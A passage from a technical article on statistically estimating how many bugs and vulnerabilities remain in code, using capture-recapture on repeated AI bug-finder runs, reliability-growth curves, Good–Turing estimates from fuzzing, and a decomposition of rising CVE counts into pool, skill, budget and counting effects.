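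These rates measure different things. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate reports in the records of projects such as Chromium and Android, while RAND compared secret vulnerabilities with public ones. Duplicate reports are rarer when developers fix bugs quickly, because nobody can rediscover a bug that has been fixed. People may also not bother to report a bug if they know somebody else already has. But people who hunt for the same rewards may look in the same places and find the same bugs. A high rediscovery rate could therefore mean that few vulnerabilities are left, or that many people are finding the same easy ones.

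### Ten runs of one model

Repeating an AI search costs far less than repeating a human inspection. In PROBE, one run of GPT-5.6 Luna over all 20 frozen projects cost about $15. Paina and colleagues ran Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3 five times. Merging reports of the same bug reduced Luna's 27,737 findings to 7,472.

On average, 57% of the findings in one Luna run also appeared in another. Each run had about 2,640 distinct findings, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the pool from two typical runs would be about 4,600. But the ten runs produced 7,472 distinct findings. For Muse Spark, the estimate from two runs would be about 12,400, but five runs produced 15,233.

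These totals include false alarms, and those that appear only once could account for part of the shortfall. PROBE's reference set of 2,457 bugs allows a cleaner check because the total is known. Each Muse Spark run found about 15.9% of them. If every bug had a 15.9% chance of being found in each run, five runs together would find 58% of the list, but the actual runs found only 26.7%. Fitting the equal-probability model (M0) to these results gives an estimate of about 660 bugs, roughly a quarter of the number on the list. Some entries on the list are wrong, but far too few to explain the gap.

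The same model does no better on Luna's findings. It implies a pool of 7,577 findings, which would leave only about 100 to find after ten runs. It also implies that runs six to ten should have added about 790 new findings, but they added 1,783, raising the total from 5,689 to 7,472.

Paina and colleagues got a much better fit from a model called the stable-beta process. In this model, each possible finding has its own chance of appearing in a run. A few appear nearly every time, and findings become more numerous as the probability falls. As the probability p gets small, the density of findings grows roughly as 1/p^(1+σ), where σ is between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated σ at 0.29 for Luna and 0.26 for Muse Spark.

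With σ above zero, the pool of possible findings is infinite, though each run reports only a limited number. After many runs, the number of distinct findings grows in proportion to r^σ, where r is the number of runs, so growth slows but never stops. The fitted model gives about 5,680 distinct findings for five Luna runs, close to the actual 5,689. It predicts about 275 new findings in an eleventh run, compared with about 37 under equal probabilities, and nearly 17,000 distinct findings after a hundred runs.

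The good fit doesn't prove that the pool is infinite. Ten runs reveal almost nothing about findings with, say, a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, so they can't distinguish an infinite pool from a very large finite one. The researchers also compared the stable-beta process with only two finite models, both of which fitted poorly: the equal-probability model and one that let probabilities vary along a particular family of curves.

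### False alarms in a growing list

A fixed piece of code contains a finite number of bugs, so if the number of distinct findings keeps growing without limit, false alarms must eventually make up almost all of them. With U real bugs and K distinct findings, the false share is at least 1 − U/K. If the PROBE projects contained 10,000 real bugs, at least 41% of the distinct findings from a hundred Luna runs would be false. But nobody knows U. Mills's formula gave an estimate of about 37,000 for these projects, and if that is right, all the findings from a hundred runs could be real.

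This result applies to the combined list, not to each run. A run can report mostly real bugs that earlier runs also found, plus a few new false alarms. Combining many such runs adds every new false alarm to the list but counts each real bug only once.

Discarding findings that appear only once might therefore help. Findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs matched a maintainer's fix 10.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% for single runs. But this also discards the hard bugs. Muse Spark's five runs combined had a recall of 26.7% on the reference set, compared with 15.9% for a typical run.

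False alarms also distort estimates of the pool. Suppose 6 of X's 30 bugs and 6 of Y's 24 were false alarms, but all 12 bugs in common were real. The true counts would be 24 and 18, so the estimated pool would fall from 60 to 36, and the number left to find from 18 to 6.

False alarms could greatly inflate the estimate in Echo's test of three models, where only one model reported 100 of the 121 potential issues and two models reported another 20. Chao's formula estimates at least 288 issues in total, but if half of the 100 were false alarms, the estimate would fall to 113. Evaluators therefore need to check findings before they count the overlap. Checking only the findings that several models share would not remove these false alarms.

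### When two reports describe the same bug

Small errors in matching reports can change the answer just as much. In the example of X and Y, if the evaluator misses three of the twelve matches, the estimated pool rises to 80 bugs, and 35 seem to remain. If the evaluator instead mistakes three pairs of different bugs for matches, the estimate falls to 48, and only 9 seem to remain.

Whether two reports match also depends on what counts as one bug. Three unsafe uses of the same faulty function could be one bug or three. PROBE counts two reports as the same bug if one fix would resolve both. When a language model applied this test, its precision averaged 98.8% and its recall 97.6% against pairs that experts had checked.

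Merging all ten runs is harder than judging pairs. If finding 1 matches finding 2 and finding 2 matches finding 3, PROBE counts all three as one bug, even if 1 and 3 don't match. A single wrong match can therefore join two large groups of reports. A missed match may not affect a bug with many reports, because other matches still connect them. But it can split a bug with two reports into two bugs with one report each, and Chao's formula depends on these rare bugs.

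Duplicates are common when companies scan at large scale. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a shared system that had received 13,841 findings across 145 repositories, mostly from one harness. Using a test similar to PROBE's, Cloudflare identified 5,442 of them (39%) as duplicates of another finding or an existing ticket. This count excludes duplicates that Cloudflare had already merged within the harness.

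The 39% can't be used as the overlap in a capture-recapture estimate, because it mixes repeated scans, different harnesses and old tickets, and Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings each pair of searches shared. Cloudflare also declines to give a recall figure, because it has no list of all the real bugs in its code.

### Which finders to pair

Repeated runs of one finder are the easiest samples to collect, and they are useful mainly for a lower bound. In Cloudflare's experience, a single run of its original audit prompt found about half the bugs that several runs would catch, and the bugs it found tended to be simpler. This pattern makes estimates from A's repeated runs too low.

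Switching to a different model may not help much. Paina and colleagues checked whether other models found the same reference bugs as Luna. Other models found a bug 5% of the time when none of nine Luna runs had found it, and 87% of the time when all nine had. If the models had agreed only on which types of bug are easy, the figure would have stayed between 12% and 17%. Different models thus find many of the same easy bugs, so an estimate of the total number of bugs based on the overlap between two models will usually be too low. Cloudflare reports that each model finds a different share of the bugs, but the models could still have many bugs in common.

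Finders that work in different ways can instead make the estimate too high. In the experiment on simulated railway signalling, the second program contained eight faults. Applying Lincoln–Petersen to the average results gives about six faults for two testers, seven for two people who checked the code, and nine for one of each. Pairing a fuzzer with an AI code reader could also make the estimate too high if each mostly finds bugs that the other can't. An evaluator could compare estimates from similar and dissimilar pairs, but the true number might not lie between them, because a fuzzer and a code reader could both miss the same obscure bugs.

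The searches also have to be independent. Cloudflare's current harness creates extra tasks for the parts of the code it has searched least, and rewrites its prompts after missed or shallow searches. This helps find more bugs, but it reduces the overlap between earlier and later passes, so capture-recapture would probably overestimate the total number of bugs. A finder that reads the project's existing bug reports can cause a similar problem, since it may skip the bugs they describe. Finders that search different parts of the code will also find fewer of the same bugs, even if few remain.

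Lincoln–Petersen would work well if just one of the two finders were equally likely to detect every bug, because the covariance would then be zero. For example, if a finder with a 30% chance of detecting each of the 200 bugs searched the same code as A, it would on average report 60 bugs, including 25.5 of A's 85. Those averages give an estimate of 85 × 60 / 25.5 = 200. An evaluator could try to approximate such a finder by choosing files at random and paying experts to find every bug in them. If the experts missed mostly hard bugs, though, the estimate would again be too low.

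## Can the pace of discovery show how many bugs remain?

Overlap estimates need at least two separate searches of the same code, but most projects have only a dated list of the bugs that people found and fixed. If discoveries slow down while people search as hard as before, the code is probably running out of bugs that those people can find. To predict how many more will be found, an evaluator can fit a curve, called a reliability-growth model, to bug discoveries over time or effort and then extend it.

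### Four models and their totals

The Jelinski–Moranda model dates from 1972. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), it assumes that the code starts with a fixed number of bugs, N, that each bug is equally likely to cause a failure, and that developers fix each one immediately without adding others. If testing runs into any given bug at a rate φ, the expected number found by time t is

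N × (1 − e^(−φt))

Every fix lowers the program's failure rate by the same amount, φ.

The Goel–Okumoto model has the same curve, *a* × (1 − e^(−bt)), and also treats all bugs as equally easy to find. *The Use of Cuckoo Search in Estimating the Parameters* (2013) explains that the model differs in treating the number of bugs as random, so *a* is only an expected total.

Littlewood's 1981 model lets bugs differ in difficulty. Each bug has its own rate of discovery, and the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. The expected number found by time t is

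N × (1 − (β / (β + t))^α)

The average rate among the bugs still in the code is α / (β + t). It falls as testing removes the easier bugs.

The Musa–Okumoto model has no finite total. Its formula is

k × ln(1 + θt)

where k and θ are constants. Each discovery lowers the failure rate by about the same proportion, so the rate never reaches zero and the number of bugs found grows without limit. After long testing, the rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, the pattern that Brady and colleagues described in large systems.

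Suppose testers find 60 bugs in one month and 30 in the next, with the same effort. All four models can match these two numbers exactly:

| Model | Expected in month 3 | Found by month 10 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda, Goel–Okumoto | 15 | 120 | 120 |
| Littlewood, with α = 1 | 18 | 150 | 180 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 20 | 177 | No limit |

A monthly count of this size typically varies by about four through chance alone, so the third month is unlikely to show which model is right. Littlewood's total of 180 also depends on the choice of α. It would be close to 120 if α were very large, and could be arbitrarily large if α were close to zero.

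Tests of these models usually measure how well they forecast failures. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) compared several on real projects and found that the Littlewood–Verrall model gave very accurate predictions. But accurate short-term forecasts are weak evidence about the total number of bugs, because models that estimate very different totals can make nearly the same forecasts.

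The data also have to show discovery slowing down. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) warns that the models may not give reasonable results otherwise. Curl's record for 2026 would not meet this condition, because confirmed vulnerabilities became much more frequent.

### Vulnerability curves for browsers

Security researchers have fitted similar curves to vulnerability reports. The Alhazmi–Malaiya model is S-shaped, and the number of vulnerabilities reported by time t is

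B / (B × C × e^(−ABt) + 1)

B is the eventual total, while A and C determine how quickly reports build up. Reports are rare at first, while people learn how the software works, then arrive steadily, and finally tail off. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, attribute the final decline to people losing interest in outdated software. If they are right, B is the number of vulnerabilities people will report before they stop looking, and the code could contain many more.

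Nguyen and Massacci tested eight models on 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. They fitted each model to a release's first six months of reports, then to its first seven months, and so on, which produced more than 32,000 curves. They checked how well each curve predicted later reports.

The best model was a straight line during a browser's first year and the Alhazmi–Malaiya curve for browsers between one and three years old. No model was good for older browsers, and none predicted well 24 months ahead. A straight line never levels off, so the best model for a young browser can't be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain. Even the Alhazmi–Malaiya curve fitted well in only 39% of cases and clearly failed in 23%, with the rest inconclusive.

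The eight included the Goel–Okumoto and Musa–Okumoto formulas, under other names. Both fitted acceptably at first and poorly later. Another model, in which failures become rarer in proportion to 1/t from the start, clearly failed for 90% of the releases when fitted to their whole history. Nguyen and Massacci take this failure as the first evidence that security and reliability follow different laws. But the model may have failed because of how time was measured. Brady and colleagues' 1/t pattern is based on the number of tests, which can vary widely from month to month.

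Researchers also have to decide what to count. Nguyen and Massacci found one Firefox flaw that had one entry in Mozilla's security advisories but three each in its bug tracker and the US national vulnerability database. Combining counts from different versions can also mislead, because successive Firefox versions could differ in 30% or more of their code. The combined count for Firefox 1.0 and 1.5 had a trend that neither version had alone.

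### Three curves for the PROBE bugs

The PROBE benchmark avoids the problem of changing code because all its reference bugs were present on January 1, 2025. Paina and colleagues used the fix dates to estimate how many of the bugs present on that date the maintainers would eventually fix. They excluded three projects with very few reference bugs, leaving 2,445 bugs in 17 projects.

They measured time in bug-fixing commits, with each commit counting as one unit. Across the 17 projects, the number of these commits ranged from 175 to 378 a month. If time were measured in calendar months, a month when maintainers were busy with other work would look like one when old bugs were running out. Counting commits avoids this because a month with fewer fixes counts as less time.

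This clock corrects for how much fixing maintainers do, but not for how they divide it between old and new bugs. A commit that fixes only a bug from 2026 still moves the clock forward. If maintainers turn their attention to new features, a smaller share of commits will fix old bugs, even if plenty remain.

Paina and colleagues tried three curves. The exponential has the same shape as Goel–Okumoto and gives every remaining bug the same constant chance of being fixed by the next commit. The Weibull lets that chance rise or fall over time, and the lognormal allows a much longer tail of late fixes. To test the curves, the researchers fitted them to the first half of each project's commits and predicted how many bugs maintainers would fix in the second half, when the actual number was 1,049. They then refitted the curves to all the data and extended them:

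| Curve | Predicted for second half | Total within 5 years | Total within 10 years | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 928 | 5,195 | 7,197 | 13,030 |
| Weibull | 957 | 5,326 | 7,471 | 15,089 |
| Lognormal | 1,008 | 5,884 | 9,389 | 747,859 |

The predictions for the second half differ by 80 bugs, and the eventual totals differ by a factor of 57. The fit depends only on how the observed fixes are spread over the 18 months, because each project's unknown total cancels out of the calculation. A curve that predicts no fixes after the 18 months would fit equally well. The number of bugs already fixed is therefore a lower bound on the total, but the data don't provide an upper bound.

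The lognormal made the best prediction for the second half, but its estimate of the total number of bugs is very hard to believe, at about two for every three lines of code. Half of them would still be there after several million bug-fixing commits in each project, which would take about 35,000 years at the average project's recent pace. An evaluator could reject this total as absurd, but would need information other than the timing data to do so.

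All three curves predicted too few fixes in the second half. Discoveries of old bugs may tail off more slowly than the curves allow, or maintainers may have started using better tools during the window, when AI bug finders were improving quickly. The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### When a better finder arrives

All these curves assume that the same sort of search continues. When the testers found 60 bugs and then 30, the Goel–Okumoto curve put the eventual total at 120. If a new AI finder joins them in the third month and brings that month's yield to 90, the total reaches 180, even though nobody has added any bugs. The curve had estimated only how many bugs the original testers could find.

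In *Approaching zero bugs* (2026), Stenberg compares new tools to a better pool filter, which removes more of the rubbish already there. Forecasts based on the old tools quickly go wrong. In an April 2026 post, *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg estimated that curl might publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities that year, assuming the current trend continued. By early November, curl had confirmed 81.

An evaluator can add a changepoint, a date when the rate of discovery may jump, to the statistical model. This can show whether a jump is too large to be chance and roughly when it happened. For example, Firefox's security fixes jumped in April 2026 by far more than chance would explain, since chance would typically move the earlier monthly counts by only about eight. The date also helps narrow down the causes, because it rules out any AI model released after the jump and suggests that one first used around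 that time might explain it.

But a changepoint doesn't identify the cause. More searchers, more computing, a looser definition of a vulnerability or a large batch of carelessly written new code could all produce the same jump. Knowing when each bug entered the code would rule out only the last of these.

Adding a changepoint also doesn't fix the estimate of the total. The earlier data describe the earlier finder, so the new curve has to be fitted almost entirely to new data. In the example, one month with the new finder isn't enough to estimate how many bugs remain. If the new finder's yield falls from 90 bugs in its first month to 45 in its second, a Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to those two months puts the total at 270, including the 90 bugs found before the new finder arrived. If an even better finder arrives in month five, that estimate fails too.

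### The chance that the next input finds something new

In fuzzing, Good–Turing estimation is used to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new. This is a narrower problem than estimating how many bugs remain, and it doesn't require knowing the total. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

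Let p be the chance that one random input triggers a particular bug. The chance that n inputs miss the bug and the next one triggers it is p × (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that exactly one of the n inputs triggers it is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the chance of a new discovery. Adding up over all bugs gives

chance of something new ≈ bugs triggered exactly once / number of inputs

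The denominator is the number of inputs, not the number of distinct bugs. The estimate works for any mixture of easy and hard bugs, which is a large advantage over Jelinski–Moranda. But it requires the inputs to be independent and each bug's chance of being found to stay the same.

Böhme applied this to a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. The fuzzer, AFL, never crashed the program, so Böhme counted paths through the code instead of bugs. An input that caused a crash would count as taking a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new crash.

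After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, which gives a chance of about 1 in 142,000 that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million. AFL ran 1.3 million inputs in about 15 minutes, so this bound doesn't rule out a crash in the next 15 minutes.

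Böhme also used Chao's formula to estimate the total number of paths that AFL could reach. His figures imply an estimate of about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, so the 24-hour estimate was too low by at least 190. In this case, estimating the total was harder than estimating the chance of the next discovery.

The same reasoning works for repeated runs of an AI finder. The number of bugs that only one run reported, divided by the number of runs, estimates how many new bugs another run would add. After ten runs on the 200 bugs from earlier sections, finder A would on average have about 31 bugs that only one run reported, which correctly predicts about three new bugs in the next run. But 60 bugs remain, and B would find about 12 of them in a single run. A low estimate for A can therefore be a reason to switch to B.

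### Biases in adaptive search

Many fuzzers adapt their search as they run. A greybox fuzzer, for example, keeps the inputs that reached new code and modifies them to reach more. In Böhme's experiment, the greybox fuzzer AFL had run 70.5% of libjpeg-turbo's statements after ten minutes. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3% because AFL had adapted its search.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) describe adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. The chance of finding a specific error rises during the search, so estimates of the remaining risk based on past inputs can be too low. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that, in the 2021 paper's evaluation, existing methods significantly underestimated the risk and the paper's own method was more realistic. An AI finder that discovers one bug and then looks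 for similar mistakes elsewhere is also adaptive, so its past runs may be a poor guide to its next one.

Later work has tried to improve both the estimates and the forecasts. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) constructs estimators with less bias or smaller errors than Good–Turing. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues predict how quickly a fuzzer will reach new code later in a search, accounting for adaptive bias. Estimates of total reachable code are difficult to check because nobody can work out the exact amount for a real program. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to test how reliable such estimators are.

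The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. If one input enters a function that no other input has reached, it may run 50 new blocks of code at once. All 50 then count as seen once, although the fuzzer made only one discovery. Lee and Böhme found that ignoring these dependencies between blocks leads to a large overestimate, and they developed an estimator that accounts for them. An engineer who relied on the older estimate could keep fuzzing long after it stopped being useful. Adaptive bias makes the estimate too low, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

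*Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives a simple example in which Good–Turing fails however much data there is. Someone draws random items from an enormous collection and writes each one down two, three or four times in a row, with equal probability. Each item fills three entries on average, so about a third of the entries are new items. But almost no item appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate falls towards zero as the list grows.

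AI harnesses could easily produce similar data. If every agent that finds a bug passes it to a second agent, and both reports go into the count, no bug will appear exactly once. The estimate would be zero even if every new agent were still finding new bugs. Evaluators should count independent runs, not confirmations from later stages of the same run.

### Users instead of fuzzers

In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the same fraction to reports from people testing software before release. If 1,000 reports include 20 bugs that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered bug is 2%. They argue that this chance matters more for a release decision than the number of bugs, since ten bugs in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

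The fraction they call a conservative upper bound is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true chance was 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples, so a developer could not treat it as a guarantee.

The method also needs a record of every encounter with a bug, including repeats. In an ordinary bug tracker with one entry per bug, every bug would seem to have been encountered only once, so the estimate would be 100%. A further problem for security is that attackers look for the rare bugs that users almost never encounter.

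### Searches that find nothing

When a fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities, the Good–Turing estimator gives an upper bound on the chance that its next input will find one. An evaluator also needs to know the finder's recall to estimate how many bugs remain.

Suppose an evaluator models the number of bugs in a target as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, and the finder detects each bug independently with a probability equal to its recall. The finder then finds 20 × recall bugs on average, and the chance that it finds none is e^(−20 × recall).

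| Recall | Chance of finding nothing | Bugs expected to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 18 |
| 50% | about 1 in 22,000 | 10 |
| 90% | about 1 in 66 million | 2 |

If an evaluator expects 20 bugs before a search with 10% recall, finding none is unsurprising and leaves 18 expected bugs. With 90% recall, finding none would be almost impossible, so an evaluator who found none should doubt the original estimate of 20, the recall figure, or both.

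An evaluator who has no good estimate of the pool can still use the same formula to set an upper limit. If a search finds no bugs, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of bugs is about 3 divided by the recall. That is 30 bugs for a recall of 10% and about 3 for a recall of 90%. If the recall is unknown, the evaluator can't set a limit, because a finder that can't detect any bugs would also find none.

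The estimate of how many bugs remain also depends on which bugs were used to measure recall. Finder A had a recall of 42.5% on the original pool of easy and hard bugs, but it detects only 5% of the hard ones. If A found nothing in heavily audited code, an evaluator would conclude that the code had at most about 7 bugs using the first figure, or 60 using the second. Curl's empty scans of August 2026 missed flaws that AISLE reported soon afterwards, so their recall on the remaining bugs was evidently low.

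Evaluators could estimate a finder's recall on heavily audited code by planting bugs that resemble the ones earlier searches missed, then running the finder again with the same budget. If its original run found nothing, that result is good evidence that few bugs remain if the finder now catches most of the planted bugs, but weak evidence if it catches hardly any.

### The age of newly found bugs

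In *Approaching zero bugs*, Stenberg proposes a different way to tell whether a project is running out of bugs. If tools can find nearly everything, developers should soon be fixing only recently introduced bugs, and the age of newly found bugs should fall towards zero. The curl project records the age of vulnerabilities but not of ordinary bugs.

By April 2026, neither the average age of curl's vulnerabilities nor the number of bug fixes had started to fall. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, though he warned that data from one project are very weak evidence. The old flaws that curl fixed in June and September support his conclusion.

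The ages of the reported bugs help separate the old stock from the new bugs that developers keep adding. Suppose a project has 100 old bugs that a finder can detect, and developers add five new ones at the start of every month. Each month, the finder has a 30% chance of reporting each of these bugs that is still there. In the first month it reports about 30 old bugs and one or two new ones. By the twelfth it reports five or six bugs, nearly all of them new, and the monthly yield then stays at about five. The ages show that the old stock has almost run out, which someone looking only at the counts could miss.

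But the ages show only that the finder has used up the old bugs it can detect. If the project had another 100 old bugs that the finder could never detect, every number in the example would be the same. A fall in age is much stronger evidence that few old bugs remain if several different kinds of finder all stop reporting old bugs.

A rise in the average age of the bugs found is also ambiguous. A better finder usually starts with old bugs that its predecessors missed, so the average can rise just as the project begins to work through its old bugs faster. Stenberg suggests that the number of bug fixes may similarly rise before it falls.

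Stenberg's chart would also be slow to show a change, because it averages over all the vulnerabilities curl has ever published, which numbered 188 by the end of April. If the first 180 had an average age of seven years and the next eight were all brand new, the average would fall only to 6.7 years. Plotting the ages for each release separately would show the drop immediately.

Finally, the ages of the bugs found depend on where people look. Projects increasingly run AI tools on each new change before accepting it, and these tools find young bugs no matter how many old ones remain. Ages are a much better guide when they come from searches that covered the whole codebase.

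## How much of a rise in findings comes from spending, tools and counting rules?

The date of a jump in discoveries helps narrow down its causes, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. Suppose a company switches to a new AI finder and its yield rises 12-fold. The company probably spent more on searching too, and it may have relaxed its rules for what counts as a bug. To work out how much better the new finder is, an evaluator has to estimate the other effects and divide them out.

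### Four ratios

The expected yield is the size of the pool times the average detection probability. That probability depends on both the finder's skill and its budget, and the published count also depends on the rules for confirming bugs. A rise in yield is therefore the product of four ratios:

new yield / old yield = pool × skill × budget × counting

The pool ratio is the size of the new pool divided by the size of the old one. The skill ratio is the new finder's recall divided by the old finder's, with both on the old budget. The budget ratio is the number of bugs the new finder reports on the new budget divided by the number it reports on the old one. The counting ratio is the bug count under the new rules divided by the count under the old rules, for the same findings.

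If the pool is 0.95 of its former size, the extra budget triples the yield and looser counting multiplies it by 1.2, then

skill = 12 / (0.95 × 3 × 1.2) ≈ 3.5

The answer depends heavily on the budget ratio, which outsiders can rarely find out:

| Assumed budget ratio | Skill ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 1.0 |

In the last row, extra spending and looser counting explain the whole rise, so the new finder is no better than the old one. Uncertainty about the other ratios widens the range further. If the pool ratio is between 0.8 and 1, the budget ratio between 2 and 5, and the counting ratio between 1.1 and 1.5, the skill ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.8.

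The pool ratio also measures only how many bugs remain, not how hard they are to find. If earlier fixes removed mostly easy bugs, the calculated skill ratio will be too low. In the earlier example, finder A's first search left 115 of the 200 bugs, a pool ratio of 0.58, but its next search found only a quarter as many bugs. An evaluator who divided that quarter by 0.58 would conclude that A's skill had fallen by more than half, although it hadn't changed.

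### Spending at 21 organisations

The budget ratio is the main obstacle to interpreting the rise in high and critical vulnerabilities that Epoch AI measured at 21 organisations. These organisations had been using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, and their counts rose to 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May.

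The programme came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total spending. An evaluator can't calculate the budget ratio without knowing how much the organisations had spent on searching before. If the extra spending alone would have raised May's count by a factor of 3.6, and the pools and counting rules stayed the same, the skill ratio would be 1.

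Epoch AI reached a clearer conclusion about exploit development, which means turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of this ability, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

This comparison is cleaner because each benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores them the same way, so the pool and counting ratios are close to 1. Budgets may still differ, since the scores come from many testers. The version of the model matters too. Some of the published test results that made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look similar came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about level with GPT-5.5.

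### The cost of finding one more bug

The benefit of a larger budget depends on how far the search has already gone. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this with more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. They recorded when each fuzzing run made its discoveries, then divided those times to calculate what a faster search would have found. For example, they treated eight hours of fuzzing on one machine as one hour on eight machines. Real machines would lose some time coordinating, so the same speedup would take more machines than this method assumes.

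Across 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, each doubling of the number of machines uncovered roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities. Finding each additional vulnerability in the same time therefore takes exponentially more machines. In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical example, Google's fuzzers have stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines, then find five more on 2.5 million. Once Google fixes those, an attacker with the same fuzzers would need 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find at most five more.

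If there are about as many bugs at each level of difficulty, each doubling of the search makes about the same number of additional bugs possible to find. The Musa–Okumoto curve, which models the number of bugs found over testing time, follows the same pattern after long testing.

A budget ratio measured on one target may therefore be badly wrong for another. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds two bugs, so sixteen times the budget adds eight. That increase would take a search of neglected code from 40 bugs to 48, a ratio of only 1.2, and a search of hardened code from one bug to nine, a ratio of 9.

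Finding known bugs again is much cheaper than finding new ones. Böhme and Falk show that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time. Doubling the search nearly doubles the chance of finding one rare, known bug, so a test in which each finder looks for such a bug can exaggerate what extra spending would achieve in a search for new ones.

AI agents also find more when they spend more. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on PROBE, their benchmark of bugs that maintainers later fixed, at four levels of reasoning effort:

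| Reasoning effort | Cost | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $8 | 5.3% |
| Medium | $15 | 7.6% |
| High | $55 | 13.0% |
| Extra high | $131 | 17.3% |

Each doubling of the cost added about three percentage points to recall. Very little of this increase is due to luck, since the standard deviation of recall across ten runs at medium effort was about half a point. With the same model and harness, sixteen times the spending gave 3.3 times the recall. If the 21 organisations had increased their spending by a similar factor and got a similar return, that alone would explain most of May's rise. This is only a rough guide, though, because most of PROBE's bugs are not vulnerabilities.

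Differences in budget can reverse a comparison between models. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol found 16.9% of the bugs and Luna found 7.6%, but Sol cost $678 and Luna cost $15. At extra high effort, Luna did slightly better than Sol for about a fifth of Sol's cost. Sol's cheapest run cost $276 and found 11.4% of the bugs. Luna therefore found more bugs at equal spending on this benchmark. These costs depend on OpenAI's prices, so a comparison at equal computing time could turn out differently.

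### A better harness for the same model

In the four-ratio formula, the skill ratio covers the model and harness together, so a company that improves its harness can appear to have a much better model. Paina and colleagues tested two models with three set-ups. In the first and simplest, one agent session audited a whole project. The second split each project into small groups of files and gave each group its own session with a minimal prompt. The third, the full harness, used the same groups but added detailed instructions, a description of the project and information about how its functions call each other.

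| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 5: recall (cost) | GPT-5.6 Luna: recall (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| One session per project | 0.6% ($94) | 0.9% ($1) |
| One session per group of files | 5.3% ($487) | 5.8% ($18) |
| Full harness | 7.9% ($421) | 7.6% ($15) |

The full harness multiplied Sonnet's recall by 13 and Luna's by about 8. Some of this gain comes from the larger budget, because the full harness cost more than four times as much as the single session for Sonnet and about fifteen times as much for Luna. A fairer test would have repeated the single session until it cost as much as the full harness. With the single session, each model reported fewer than 100 findings across all 20 projects, so it evidently stopped long before running out of bugs.

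The last two rows are better evidence that the harness itself matters. The full harness cost less than the minimal prompts for both models, yet it found 1.5 times as many of the reference bugs with Sonnet and 1.3 times as many with Luna.

Paina and colleagues also ran Luna in Hound, an existing harness for security audits, where it found 3.2% of the bugs for $129. In their own harness, Luna at extra high effort found 17.3% for $131, more than five times as many at almost the same cost. Hound was at a disadvantage because it is designed to find security flaws, while PROBE covers bugs of all kinds.

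To measure how much better a new model is, an evaluator should therefore keep the harness and the budget fixed. Mozilla changed both its harness and its model between the two Firefox scans, so the skill ratio for those scans would describe the whole system, not just Mythos Preview.

### What the 2026 CVE surge counts

The number of published CVEs more than doubled in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI. Both counts exceed the revised full-year forecast in June, which was about 66,000 according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

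Even if Bressers is right, the surge doesn't show how much better AI finders became, because many more people may have started using them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes. Organisations that issue CVE identifiers cleared old backlogs, and GitHub's system for publishing security advisories grew. Both raise the counting ratio. People also began to examine open-source projects that had received little scrutiny, which raises the pool ratio because each project adds bugs that nobody had looked for.

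The measured rise in findings depends heavily on the severity threshold. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of vulnerabilities rated critical roughly halved as the total grew. If the total doubles while the critical share halves, the number of critical vulnerabilities stays the same. An evaluator who counts every vulnerability would then report that discoveries had doubled, while one who counts only critical ones would report no change.

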